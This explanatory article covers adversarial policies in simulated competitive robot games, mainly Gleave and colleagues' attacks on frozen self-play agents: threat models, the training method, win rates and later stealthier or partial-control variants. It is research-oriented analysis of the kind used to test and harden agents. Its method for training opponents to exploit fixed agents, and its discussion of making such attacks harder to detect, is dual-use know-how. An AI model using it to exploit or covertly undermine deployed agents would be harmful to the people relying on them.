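# Adversarial policies in simulated competitive games: how trained opponents make strong reinforcement learning agents fail

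## What is an adversarial policy, and in which games was it found?

An adversarial policy is a way of playing a game that an attacker trains, by trial and error, to beat one particular opponent. That opponent, called the victim, is a trained AI agent that no longer changes. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) showed in *Adversarial Policies* that such attacks work against strong agents in simulated contests between two robots. In one contest, You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. A blocker with ordinary training wins 47% of episodes (single rounds of the game) against a certain runner. The adversarial blocker wins 86% against the same runner without ever standing up. It drops to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner falls over without being touched.

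The idea of an adversarial policy comes from research on image classifiers, which can mislabel a picture after changes too small for a person to notice. These altered inputs are called adversarial examples, and later work attacked game-playing agents the same way, by altering the images they received. Gleave and colleagues asked whether an attacker who cannot alter the victim's inputs directly could get a similar effect just by moving a body in front of the victim.

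### Agents, policies and rewards

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training an agent through trial and error. The agents here are simulated robots. The simulation advances in short timesteps. At each one, the agent receives an observation, a list of numbers describing part of the current situation, and chooses an action, a set of commands to its joints. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and in these experiments it is a neural network. An episode runs from the starting positions to a win, a loss or the time limit.

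Training is guided by the reward, a number that the agent receives during or at the end of an episode. If $r_t$ is the reward at timestep $t$, training looks for the policy with the highest expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. *Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, 2026) describes the central idea as specifying the agent's goal and leaving open how it should behave. The blocker could end up on the ground because its reward depended on winning and did not favour standing, running or blocking.

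Both the victims and the adversaries of Gleave and colleagues learned through Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO alternates between playing and updating. The current policy plays for a while, and the algorithm records each observation, action and reward. It then goes over this record several times, adjusting the network so that actions which turned out better than expected become more probable and the rest less so. Squeezing too much out of one batch of play can wreck a policy that was working, so PPO limits how far each update pays off. For each recorded action it maximises

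$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big),$$

where $\hat{A}_t$ estimates how much better the action did than the policy's average, and $\rho_t$ is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the setting for victims and adversaries alike, there is nothing to gain from making a good action more than 1.2 times as probable in one update. The limit makes a large difference. Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the algorithm on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The version with clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, while the version with no limit averaged −0.39, dragged below zero by one task on which it did far worse than random.

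### Self-play, equilibrium and exploitability

In self-play, an agent learns a competitive game by playing against copies or past versions of itself. If the two sides have different roles, it plays against another agent that is learning at the same time. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, credit self-play with strategies beyond human expertise in Go, chess, poker and video games.

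In rock-paper-scissors, if a win scores +1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, the game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one player gains the other loses. The best response to a player who always plays rock is the policy that scores highest against them, which is to always play paper. But a player who always plays paper loses to scissors, and one who always plays scissors loses to rock. The only safe policy is to choose each move at random with probability one third. If both players do that, neither can gain by changing policy alone. Self-play aims to find a pair of policies like this, each a best response to the other, which is called a Nash equilibrium.

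Exploitability measures how far a policy is from that kind of safety. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, build it from the shortfall

$$\delta(\pi) = v^* - v(\pi, b(\pi)),$$

where $v^*$ is what the player earns when both sides play the equilibrium, $b(\pi)$ is the opponent's best response to the policy $\pi$, and $v(\pi, b(\pi))$ is what $\pi$ earns against it. In rock-paper-scissors $v^*$ is 0. A player who always chooses rock loses every round to paper, so the shortfall is 1. Somebody who plays rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each still loses to paper, though by only $\tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{4} = \tfrac{1}{4}$ of a point per round on average. For the even mixture the shortfall is 0.

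Nobody can compute the best response exactly in a large game, but one can train for it, because once one player's policy is fixed, the other player faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. An adversarial policy is the result of such training. It need not be the best response, so its results give only a lower bound on how exploitable the victim is. Timbers and colleagues caution against reading exploitability as a measure of skill, since a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns. They suggest also looking at how much training it takes to find the exploit.

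A runner playing an equilibrium strategy might still lose many episodes, since the game may favour the blocker, but no change of blocker could push its results below the equilibrium level. Replacing the normal blocker with an adversarial one raised the blocker's win rate from 47% to 86% against the same runner, so the runner and its normal opponent were not in equilibrium.

Researchers already knew that self-play can miss the equilibrium. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, point out that self-play assumes an agent that beats its latest predecessor also beats all the earlier ones. That assumption fails in rock-paper-scissors, where an agent that starts with rock learns paper to beat itself, then scissors, then rock again. Practising against a sample of all past versions can help. In *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized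 Framework* (2020), agents playing a variant of rock-paper-scissors cycled when they trained only against their latest version, but not when they sampled opponents from their full history. Physical contests seemed less prone to this problem. Gleave (2020), in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, notes that professional soccer players and sumo wrestlers reliably beat amateurs, which suggests that players can be ranked by skill without such cycles.

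### The games

The games come from *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017). Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues built them at OpenAI to see whether simple games would lead agents to develop complicated physical skills. The games run in MuJoCo, a program that simulates the physics of jointed bodies. One body is a humanoid with 23 degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving) and 17 motorised joints. The other, the ant, is a four-legged robot with 12 degrees of freedom and 8 motorised joints. Bansal and colleagues also published the trained networks, which became the victims. The table gives the rules as Gleave and colleagues applied them.

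| Game | Bodies | Roles | Who wins | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | Humanoids | Kicker (victim) and goalie | The kicker, if the ball goes between the posts; otherwise the goalie, provided it stays within 3 units of the goal | 3 |
| You Shall Not Pass | Humanoids | Runner (victim) and blocker | The runner, if it reaches the finish line; otherwise the blocker | 1 |
| Sumo Humans | Humanoids | Two wrestlers on a round arena | The player still standing after the other has fallen | 3 |
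| Sumo Ants | Ants | Two wrestlers on a round arena | As in Sumo Humans | 4 |

Gleave and colleagues left out one of the original games, Run to Goal, because it differs from You Shall Not Pass only in the win condition.

Each robot receives the angles and velocities of its own joints, the contact forces on its own body, and its opponent's relative position and joint angles, but it has no camera. Humanoids also receive other data about themselves, such as the forces in their motors. In Sumo, agents also receive the orientation of the torso, each player's distance from the edge of the ring and the time remaining. In Kick and Defend, they receive the ball's position relative to the agent, the goal and the posts. The victim's network therefore receives information about the opponent mainly as a short list of numbers describing the opponent's pose, and whoever controls the opponent's body controls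 those numbers, within the limits of physics.

The list leaves out the opponent's joint velocities. Most of the victims can make up for this because the networks for Sumo and Kick and Defend have a memory that carries information from one timestep to the next. The runner in You Shall Not Pass has no memory, so it must respond to its opponent's pose at each instant.

### How the victims learned to play

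The victims trained for between 680 and 1,360 million timesteps. A humanoid that moves at random will almost never score a goal, so a reward for winning alone would have given the victims nothing to learn from early in training. Bansal and colleagues therefore first rewarded them at every timestep for basics such as standing upright and moving forward, and phased this reward out over roughly the first 10–15% of training. After that, the reward depended only on the result of the contest.

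Each agent practiced against randomly chosen old versions of its opponent. Bansal and colleagues had first used the newest version every time, but one side would gain an early lead and the other could not recover. To measure the effect, they trained Sumo agents under four sampling rules and matched them against one another. Humanoids trained against only the latest opponent won 25% of their matches on average, compared with 63% for those trained against opponents from the more recent half of the training history and 35% for those trained against opponents from the whole history. For ants, the whole history worked best, with a 50% win rate compared with 34% for the latest opponent only. Bansal and colleagues suspect that other agents learn nothing from a beginner humanoid because it falls over within a few steps, whereas an ant moving at random on a small arena is still a useful opponent.

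The resulting agents were good at their games. Runners learned to duck under a blocker's raised arm, and kickers learned to feint before shooting. Some of the skill carried over to new situations. Bansal and colleagues exposed a Sumo humanoid to simulated gusts of wind, which it had never encountered in training. At the lowest force they tried, it stayed up for 372 timesteps on average, compared with 179 for a humanoid trained only to walk.

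OpenAI's *Competitive Self Play*, a shorter account of the project, also describes agents that had become tuned to specific opponents and failed against unfamiliar ones. The team addressed this by adding more varied opponents. Gleave and colleagues later found that the released agents beat a range of opponents, so the victims did not fail against every new opponent.

### Two differences in scoring

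The rules in the table differ from the original ones in ways that affect what counts as a successful attack. In the original You Shall Not Pass, Bansal and colleagues gave a blocker that stopped the runner 1,000 points if the blocker was standing at the end and 0 if it had fallen. Under that scheme, the blocker in the opening example would have scored 0 for most of its wins, and a normal blocker had good reason to stay upright. The runner's side is the same in both versions, since the runner lost 1,000 points for failing to cross the line whether or not the blocker had fallen. The 86% is therefore a fair count of the runner's failures, but it would overstate how well the blocker did at the game earlier blockers were trained to play.

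In the original Sumo game, an episode ended in a tie if a player fell before its opponent had touched it. Gleave and colleagues changed the rule so that whichever player stays standing wins. They wanted to test whether an adversary could make the victim fall through posture alone, and under the original rule such a fall would have been a tie.

The new rule does not seem to penalise the victims for something their training had treated as harmless. Under the original rewards, each wrestler lost 1,000 points for a draw, the same as for a defeat, so a victim had good reason to stay on its feet even when nobody was near it. The rule also applies to the adversary. In Sumo it loses as soon as it falls, so it can't lie on the ground, a tactic that works very well against the runner.

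## What is the attacker allowed to do?

In all of these games, the attacker controls one robot and can change what the victim observes only by moving it. Gleave and colleagues call the resulting observations natural because they come from real events in the shared environment, not from tampering with the victim's inputs. This restriction is the core of their threat model, the set of assumptions about what an attacker can do and know.

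*Adversarial Policies: Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses examples from driving and finance to show what an attacker can and can't change. A pedestrian who steps into the road changes what a self-driving car's camera records, but can't add noise to chosen pixels or make a building disappear. A trader's orders appear in a rival's market data, but the trader can't rewrite orders that other people placed.

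### Moving a body instead of editing an input

In most earlier attacks on reinforcement learning agents, the attacker replaces the victim's observation $o$ with $o + \delta$, where $\delta$ has to be small. A common limit is $\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$, so no number in the observation changes by more than $\epsilon$. Within that limit the attacker can make any change, including ones that produce observations no real scene could. An adversarial policy can instead change the observation a great deal, for instance by dropping a standing blocker to the floor, but only in ways that a moving body can cause.

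Gleave gave a practical reason for this choice in an interview on Filan's podcast, AXRP: someone who can already write arbitrary noise into a robot's sensors has much easier ways to break the robot.

Physics and the rules of each game restrict the poses an attacker can take. The simulator doesn't let two limbs intersect, and each joint has a limited range. A goalie must stay near the goal, and a Sumo wrestler must stay on its feet and inside the arena. The blocker in You Shall Not Pass has the most freedom.

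The rules also affect which side is easier to attack from. In both games with unequal roles, the adversary plays the side that wins if nothing happens. Gleave told Filan that his team tried both roles in Kick and Defend early on, and made the goalie the adversary because that was working a little better. The goalie wins if the kicker malfunctions, but an adversarial kicker would have to make the goalie fail and then still score. Gleave suspects that such a policy exists but is harder to find.

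Another kind of attacker leaves the victim's inputs unchanged but removes some of its legal moves before it chooses one. Kujur (2026) trained such attackers in *When Actions Disappear*. The largest test used a simplified poker game with 5,531 distinct decision points for the victim. The victim's average result per hand fell from −0.09 to −3.00 under attack, but only to −0.63 when moves were removed at random. This attacker needs control over the environment, such as the platform on which the agent runs, which a rival player does not normally have.

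A loss here also doesn't necessarily mean the victim played badly, since it may be playing as well as its remaining moves allow. In the smallest game, Kuhn poker, every decision offers two moves, so removing one forces the victim to play the other. Removing a move at random at all six of the victim's decision points did nearly as much damage (−0.92) as letting the attacker choose which to remove (−0.98). Kujur tested only games with at most five moves per turn and makes no claim about robots with continuous joint commands.

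### From a two-player game to a one-player problem

Gleave and colleagues describe the contest as a two-player Markov game, which consists of:

- a set of states $S$, where a state is a full description of the situation;
- a set of actions for each player, $A_\alpha$ for the adversary and $A_\nu$ for the victim;
- a transition function $T(s' \mid s, a_\alpha, a_\nu)$, which gives the probability that state $s'$ follows state $s$ when the players choose these two actions;
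- a reward function for each player, $R_\alpha$ and $R_\nu$.

If both players are learning, what works for one depends on what the other happens to be doing at the time. The attack removes this difficulty by fixing the victim's policy $\pi_\nu$. Suppose the adversary takes action $a_\alpha$ in state $s$. The victim draws its own action from the probabilities $\pi_\nu(\cdot \mid s)$, and the game moves on according to $T$. Averaging over the victim's possible actions gives the probability of each next state as the adversary experiences it:

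$$T_\alpha(s' \mid s, a_\alpha) = \sum_{a_\nu} \pi_\nu(a_\nu \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a_\alpha, a_\nu).$$

The victim's behaviour is now part of the adversary's environment, like friction or gravity. Averaging over the victim's actions also gives the adversary's expected reward. The adversary therefore faces a Markov decision process, the standard one-player problem of reinforcement learning, and an attacker can use PPO or any other algorithm designed for such problems.

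The attacker may know the game's dynamics $T$ perfectly, since anybody can run the simulator. But the dynamics of its one-player problem, $T_\alpha$, also depend on the victim's policy $\pi_\nu$, which the attacker cannot read, so the adversary has to learn $T_\alpha$ by playing. If the victim has a memory, the reduction to a one-player problem still works as long as the state includes the memory's contents, but the adversary can't see that part of the state.

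A made-up two-state game illustrates the calculation. A guard (the adversary) and a walker (the victim) are in a corridor, either far apart or close together. At each timestep the guard approaches or retreats, and the walker advances or backs off. They are close at the next timestep only if the guard approaches and the walker advances. The guard gets +1 if the walker backs off and −1 if the walker advances, and the walker gets the opposite reward. The walker has a fixed policy and advances with probability 0.75 when the guard is far away and 0.25 when it is close.

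If the two are far apart and the guard approaches, the chance that they end up close is

$$T_\alpha(\text{close} \mid \text{far}, \text{approach}) = 0.75 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 0 = 0.75.$$

The other entries follow in the same way:

| Current state | Guard's expected reward | Chance of being close next if the guard approaches | Chance if the guard retreats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far | 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 | 0.75 | 0 |
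| Close | 0.75 − 0.25 = +0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

The guard needs only this table, and it can estimate the entries by playing many rounds and counting, without learning why the walker behaves as it does. A guard that always retreats stays far away and averages −0.5 per timestep. A guard that always approaches spends half its time close, since the share $c$ of time spent close must satisfy $c = 0.75(1-c) + 0.25c$, and so averages 0. The walker's average therefore falls from 0.5 to 0, even though the guard only changes a distance that the walker observes. A walker that always advanced would earn 1 per timestep against any guard, so the loss comes from a weakness in the walker's policy.

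### What the attacker knows about the victim

Gleave and colleagues give the attacker black-box access to the victim. The attacker can play against the victim without limit but cannot see its weights or its activations, the numbers its network computes in turning an observation into an action. The adversary sees the victim's body move and learns who won. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes attacks of this kind as needing no access to the victim's observations, actions or rewards. In a zero-sum game, though, the attacker can work out the victim's rewards by reversing the sign of the adversary's own.

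Later attacks use more information. In *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) trained adversaries to cause larger changes in the victim's actions, which requires a record of what the victim observed and did. In *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the attacker can read the victim's observations but cannot alter them. In *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021) extended the attack to games that are not zero-sum, where the adversary's own score no longer measures the harm to the victim.

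Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, went furthest by giving the adversary information from inside the victim's network. Some of their adversaries received the probabilities of the victim's next action and the victim's estimate of its future reward. Others received the victim's activations, or all three kinds of information.

| What the attack needs | What the information adds | Example |
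|---|---|---|
| Play against the victim | Wins and losses to learn from | Gleave and colleagues |
| The victim's observations and actions | Which changes in the opponent's behaviour alter the victim's actions | Wu and colleagues |
| The victim's rewards | A measure of harm in games that are not zero-sum | Guo and colleagues |
| The victim's internal activations | How the victim's network represents the situation | Casper and colleagues |

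An attack that requires less access to the victim can threaten more systems. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) ranks access to observations alone as the most widely applicable assumption, followed by matched observations and actions, and then the weights. Casper and colleagues accept that outsiders will rarely have access to a victim's internals, and recommend their method mainly to developers who want to test their own agents. In a simulated football game, their best adversaries did as well after 5 million timesteps as the black-box version did after 50 million.

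Gleave and colleagues could have used the victims' published weights as well. Because they didn't, their results apply to attackers who can only play.

### A victim that never changes

The problem reduces to a one-player problem only if the victim's policy stays the same. If the walker in the corridor began to advance more often after a run of losses, the guard's estimates would go out of date. If the walker learned to advance every time, the guard would have nothing left to exploit.

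Gleave and colleagues defend the assumption that the victim is frozen by pointing to safety-critical systems, where engineers validate a model and then freeze it so that further training can't introduce new faults. *Vulnerable Agent Identification in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the same assumption about large groups of agents, on the grounds that a deployed system does not adapt to an attack. However, freezing a model also preserves any weakness that validation missed, so an attacker who finds one can exploit it repeatedly.

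Gleave told Filan that if somebody could wipe his memory after every game of chess and keep playing him, they would probably find a move that reliably made him do something stupid. A person who remembered the earlier games might fall for it only once. Gleave's team was therefore looking for ways to make victims adapt quickly, but ordinary reinforcement learning is too slow. A kicker could lose many penalty shootouts before it gathered a million timesteps of new experience, which is still a tiny fraction of its original training.

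Unlimited play is a separate assumption, and in many settings a less realistic one. Casper and colleagues point out that experience may be expensive or capped, as it usually is when developers offer a system only through an interface they control. The adversaries of Gleave and colleagues trained for 20 million timesteps. That much experience is easy to collect in a simulator, but a physical robot making 20 decisions a second would need more than 11 days of uninterrupted play. An attacker with a private copy of the victim and a good simulator can do all the practice before the first real encounter.

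### Why zero-sum games give the cleanest test

Gleave and colleagues chose zero-sum games because an adversary that pushes the victim below its equilibrium result in such a game has found a real weakness. They knew of earlier work that had set autonomous vehicles against an adversarial car, but driving is largely cooperative, since both drivers want to avoid a collision. A driver who stops caring about that can do harm that no policy could prevent, so the harm doesn't show how well the victim drives.

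Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, show a problem with using the same method to attack agents in cooperative games. In their smallest example, the victim picks a row of a table, the adversary picks a column, and both receive the number where the two meet. One column, E, gives −1 in every row. An adversary trying to minimize the victim's score will always choose E. The victim can't learn anything from this, because no other row would have given a higher score.

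The same thing happened in a larger game, in which two players earn rewards by collecting coins of the same colour. Lauffer and colleagues attacked seven victims that had learned by different methods. All seven scored zero, including two that had scored 0.98 in training, because the adversary collected no coins. The players couldn't see each other's positions in this version of the game, so the adversary did not need to confuse the victims with its movements.

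The proposed remedy requires the adversary's policy to be a best response to at least one policy that the victim could have played. This rules out column E but still permits behaviour that is reasonable with some partners and disastrous with the victim. In a cooperative cooking game, a victim that scored 240 with a copy of itself scored 4.6 with an adversary of this kind. The victim's policy worked only if both cooks moved around each other clockwise, but the adversary moved counterclockwise. In a zero-sum game, the requirement changes nothing because the policy that hurts the victim most is already a best response to the victim's policy.

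The adversary's objective also matters, because in a game that is not zero-sum, an adversary that pursues its own reward may do well without harming the victim. Guo and colleagues found that the original attack "heavily relies upon the zero-sum assumption", so they changed the adversary's goal.

### Partial control and stealth

So far the attacker has had complete control of the opponent. Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, consider an attacker who has only some control, for example after hijacking a drone that partly resists. At each timestep the agent follows the attacker's policy $\tilde{\pi}_\alpha$ with probability $\epsilon_\pi$, and otherwise follows its normal policy $\hat{\pi}_\alpha$. Its overall behaviour is the mixture

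$$\pi_\alpha(\cdot \mid s) = (1 - \epsilon_\pi)\,\hat{\pi}_\alpha(\cdot \mid s) + \epsilon_\pi\,\tilde{\pi}_\alpha(\cdot \mid s).$$

The attack budget $\epsilon_\pi$ ranges from 0, which means no attack, to 1, which gives the attacker the full control that Gleave and colleagues assume. Suppose the guard in the corridor normally always retreats, and the attacker wants it to approach. With a budget of 0.5, the guard approaches half the time and spends 30% of its time close to the walker. The walker then averages 0.2 per timestep, compared with 0.5 without an attack and 0 under full control. The formula makes a new random draw at every timestep, so it fits intermittent interference better than a hijacker who takes over completely for a minute and then loses control.

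Liu and colleagues prove that a small budget can do only limited damage. If the victim's reward at each timestep lies between 0 and 1, the attack can change its expected total discounted reward by at most

$$\frac{2\epsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The guarantee is weak when $\gamma$ is close to 1, as they acknowledge. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the value Gleave and colleagues used, the limit is $20{,}000\,\epsilon_\pi$. But the victim's total reward can't exceed $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$ anyway, so the limit is informative only for budgets below 0.005. A similar proof gives a limit on how far the attack can change the mix of states during play, but at the same $\gamma$ that limit is informative only for budgets below about 0.01.

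The second proof matters for stealth. A blocker lying contorted on the ground is easy to spot, even in a still picture. Casper and colleagues note that the definition of an adversarial policy has never required subtlety, whereas adversarial images are supposed to look normal. Liu and colleagues wanted attacks that were harder to detect, and argued that a smaller budget would keep the game looking more like ordinary play.

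Liu and colleagues tested this in RoboSumo, a wrestling game between many-legged robots, with budgets of 0.2 and above. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the proofs establish little about budgets this large, so the evidence for stealth comes from the measurements. In one comparison, an attack with a budget of 0.2 won as often as an attack with full control but changed the distribution of the victim's most important observations much less. Across three versions of the game, budgets of 0.3 and 0.7 also produced smaller shifts than full control, by several measures of distance between distributions. Liu and colleagues also published animations in which the lower-budget attacks look more like normal play. These results suggest that limited attacks are harder to detect from the robots' poses, but they don't measure how often a human observer or an automatic detector would miss one.

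Stealth also weakens the attack. Against a victim with no special defence, the attacker scored 0.90 with full control, 0.78 with a budget of 0.7 and 0.59 with a budget of 0.3. An even contest would score 0.5 if a tie counts as half a win, as it does in the victim's score, so the stealthiest attack had only a modest advantage.

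## How was the first attack trained, and how often did it win?

Gleave and colleagues trained their adversaries with standard PPO, which has no features designed for attacking. According to Gleave, the training resembled that of the victims' practice partners, except that the victim never changed and the run was far shorter.

### Training an adversary

Each run started from a network with random weights, which played eight copies of the game in parallel against the frozen victim. PPO split each batch of 16,384 timesteps, collected across all eight copies, into four parts and made four passes through them, adjusting the network after each part. A run of 20 million timesteps had about 1,220 batches and 19,500 adjustments. Gleave and colleagues chose that length because longer runs brought diminishing returns.

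The adversary received a reward only at the end of each episode, positive if it won and negative if it lost or tied. Counting a tie as a loss matters most in Sumo, where an adversary that stays on its feet until time runs out still gets a negative reward unless the victim has fallen.

Gleave told Filan that he hadn't expected such a sparse reward to work. Unlike the victims, the adversaries got no early reward for standing and moving, and they faced a skilled opponent from the first episode. He credited his co-author Michael Dennis with being stubborn enough to keep trying.

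The adversary had plenty of wins to learn from in Kick and Defend, since even a goalie that moves at random beats the kickers in 26% to 50% of episodes. A random wrestler almost never wins at Sumo Humans, but the discount factor may have helped there, because it gives an adversary a better score for losing later, even before its first win. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a loss after 50 timesteps counts for $0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$ of its full weight at the start of the episode, and a loss after 200 timesteps counts for 0.13.

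Gleave's team also tried starting the training from a normal opponent, which already wins many episodes, instead of from random weights. The normal opponent did not improve any further. Gleave concluded that self-play had reached a local equilibrium, in which neither player gains from small changes to its policy. A very different policy may still do better, and training from random weights has a chance of finding it.

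### What the attack cost

The victims had trained for between 680 and 1,360 million timesteps, so one adversary's training amounted to between

$$\frac{20}{1360} \approx 1.5\% \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{20}{680} \approx 2.9\%$$

of its victim's. It took about 8 hours on four cores of a server processor. Gleave told Filan that a desktop PC could run any of these experiments in under 24 hours.

In his doctoral thesis, *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Gleave (2022) explains that he tracks training time because he wants evidence that the adversary exploits something specific to its victim. Anyone can beat an agent by training a better one for longer, and that would reveal nothing about the agent's weaknesses. Even a quick win would not be enough for him if it came from a more efficient way of producing strong players.

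The 1.5% to 2.9% figure covers only one training run per victim. Gleave and colleagues trained five adversaries against each victim, each from a different random seed (a number that fixes the initial weights and other chance events), and kept the best. The five runs together used 100 million timesteps, or about 7% to 15% of the victim's training. The team also tried 100 random combinations of PPO settings on two games, Kick and Defend and Sumo Humans, then chose one combination and used it for every victim.

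### Win rates against each victim

The table uses figures from Gleave's thesis to show how the best adversary did over 1,000 episodes against the victim it had trained on. The last column gives the win rate of the most successful normal opponent against the same victim. OpenAI had released one normal opponent for You Shall Not Pass, three each for Kick and Defend and Sumo Humans, and four for Sumo Ants. All numbers are percentages, and some rows don't add up to 100 because of rounding.

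| Game | Victim | Adversary wins | Victim wins | Ties | Best normal opponent wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 1 | 79 | 21 | 0 | 90 |
| Kick and Defend | 2 | 93 | 6 | 0 | 80 |
| Kick and Defend | 3 | 84 | 16 | 0 | 66 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 1 | 87 | 13 | 0 | 48 |
| Sumo Humans | 1 | 87 | 12 | 0 | 80 |
| Sumo Humans | 2 | 63 | 19 | 18 | 71 |
| Sumo Humans | 3 | 44 | 23 | 33 | 57 |
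| Sumo Ants | 1 | 11 | 59 | 30 | 47 |
| Sumo Ants | 2 | 11 | 54 | 35 | 48 |
| Sumo Ants | 3 | 6 | 57 | 37 | 44 |
| Sumo Ants | 4 | 8 | 74 | 18 | 42 |

Some of these numbers differ by a percentage point from those in the original paper's text. For You Shall Not Pass, the paper prints both 86% and 87% for the adversary, and both 47% and 48% for the normal opponent. For Sumo Humans, its text gives the adversaries 88%, 62% and 45%. The paper doesn't explain the differences, but they are too small to matter. At a true win rate of 87%, the standard error over 1,000 episodes is about one percentage point, so two separate evaluations could easily differ by that much.

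Gleave and colleagues write that the adversaries outperform normal opponents "for a majority of environments and victims". The adversary does better than the best normal opponent against four of the seven humanoid victims but none of the other four, so by this measure it falls short of a majority of all eleven. The gap is by far the largest in You Shall Not Pass, the game the paper uses as its opening illustration. In Kick and Defend, one normal goalie beats victim 1 more often than the adversary does.

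The best normal opponent is a high standard to compare against, though. Of the three normal goalies, one wins 90% of its games against kicker 1, and the other two win 32% and 42%. Against every humanoid victim, the adversary wins more often than the normal opponents do on average. The weakest adversary, which faces wrestler 3, wins 44% of its games, compared with an average of 33% for the normal opponents.

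Ties also hide some of the harm to the Sumo victims. Measured by the adversary's win rate, the attack on Wrestler 3 failed. But Wrestler 3 won only 23% of its episodes against the adversary, compared with 34% against its best normal opponent, because a third of the episodes against the adversary ended in a tie.

The humanoid adversaries' success depends mostly on facing the victim they trained against. The adversary that wins 87% against wrestler 1 wins 10% against wrestler 2 and 17% against wrestler 3, although all three victims learned the same game by the same method. Adversarial goalies transfer better, but still win only 31% to 63% against kickers they did not train on. An agent that was simply good at the game should not do this much worse when its opponent changes. These results fit Gleave's requirement that an attack exploit a specific weakness.

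The attack failed in Sumo Ants. The adversaries won between 6% and 11% of episodes, slightly more than an ant that does not move, while normal opponents won more than 40%. A later section discusses whether the ant's simpler body explains this.

In Sumo Humans, wrestler 1 wins 85% of episodes and loses 15% when it plays from the victim's side against a copy of itself, although it should win as often as it loses. Wrestlers 2 and 3 lose more often than they win against their own copies from that side. The two sides of the ring therefore don't seem to be equivalent, at least for these agents, so small differences between opponents in this game are weaker evidence than they would normally be with 1,000 episodes.

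### How the adversaries behave

In Kick and Defend, the adversarial goalie never stands up or tries to save the ball. It drops to the floor near the goal and writhes there with its limbs contorted, so a competent kicker would face an almost undefended goal. Gleave told Filan that the movement looks uncoordinated to a human, much like that of a robot taking random actions.

MIT Technology Review's *Reinforcement-learning AIs are vulnerable to a new kind of attack* (2020) describes a kicker that does "a weird little sideways dance", stamping its feet and waving an arm, before it falls over. Weights & Biases, which makes software for tracking machine learning experiments, ran the published code and recorded videos. Its *Adversarial Policies in Multi-Agent Settings* describes ordinary goalies pacing up and down to mirror the kicker. When the adversarial goalie is on the floor, the kicker hesitates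 and then may run out of time, fall on its way to the ball or miss it. In You Shall Not Pass, the ordinary blocker follows the runner and tries to get in its way, while the adversarial one curls up into a ball.

The Sumo adversary, which can't lie down without losing, kneels stably at the centre of the ring. Ordinary wrestlers stand with their legs wide apart and approach each other slowly with their arms in front of them. The adversaries filmed by Weights & Biases lean back and flail their arms to the side or behind them. Wrestler 1 tries to tackle the kneeling adversary and falls over in 88% of episodes. Gleave stressed to Filan that the adversary wasn't trying to knock its opponent over.

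Some of the success in Sumo could come from ordinary good defence, since a kneeling wrestler is low, stable and hard to topple. But defence alone is unlikely to account for the 88%, because kneeling works much better against wrestler 1 than against the other two, and the adversary trained on wrestler 1 rarely beats them.

### Keeping the best of five runs

Choosing the best of five adversaries is reasonable for an attacker, who needs only one that works. But the resulting win rates are a poor guide to how reliably a single training run succeeds. If each run had a 20% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in five would be $1 - 0.8^5 \approx 67\%$. Playing 1,000 episodes doesn't help with this, because it reduces the effect of luck in the games but not in training.

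*Adversarial Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, an online article, describes a separate attempt to reproduce the attack with the same victims and original PPO settings but a newer version of the software. The new adversary won 71% of episodes in You Shall Not Pass, again by falling to the ground and moving seemingly at random. In Kick and Defend, the adversary won 81%, and the kicker apparently failed to kick the ball and lost when time ran out. In Sumo Humans, the three adversaries won 70%, 12% and 36%. In Sumo Ants, the attack failed against every victim.

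The article's text and tables don't fully agree on these numbers. In the tables, kicker 1 wins 38% of episodes against its adversary, so the 81% can't apply to all three kickers. Wrestler 1 wins 37%, so its adversary can have won at most 63%, but the text gives 70%.

The overall pattern still matches the original. The attack works in You Shall Not Pass and Kick and Defend, but its success varies widely between the humanoid wrestlers, and it fails with ants. The result for wrestler 2 changed the most, from 63% in the original to 12% in the new attempt. With a gap that large, the original figure may depend heavily on a lucky seed or details of the software.

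### Few victims, and none of them experts

One team at OpenAI trained all eleven victims by self-play. You Shall Not Pass has only one victim, so the attack's most striking result comes from a single network. Gleave told Filan that his team used OpenAI's agents because it seemed fairer. If the team had trained its own victims, critics could have blamed the failures on bad training. In slides about the work, Gleave and colleagues list the single set of games and the reliance on self-play victims among its limitations. They add that the adversary's movements translate quite directly into what the victim observes, which might not be true in other settings.

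The victims were also strong only by the standards of their time. Gleave said in the 2020 interview that the kickers were pretty good but "not about to win the World Cup", and that whether the attack could beat a state-of-the-art system was an open question. He expected it could beat such a system if it was a neural network acting on its own. He thought a program that looks several moves ahead, as AlphaGo does in the board game Go, would be much harder to fool, because it can work out the consequences of a stupid move before making it.

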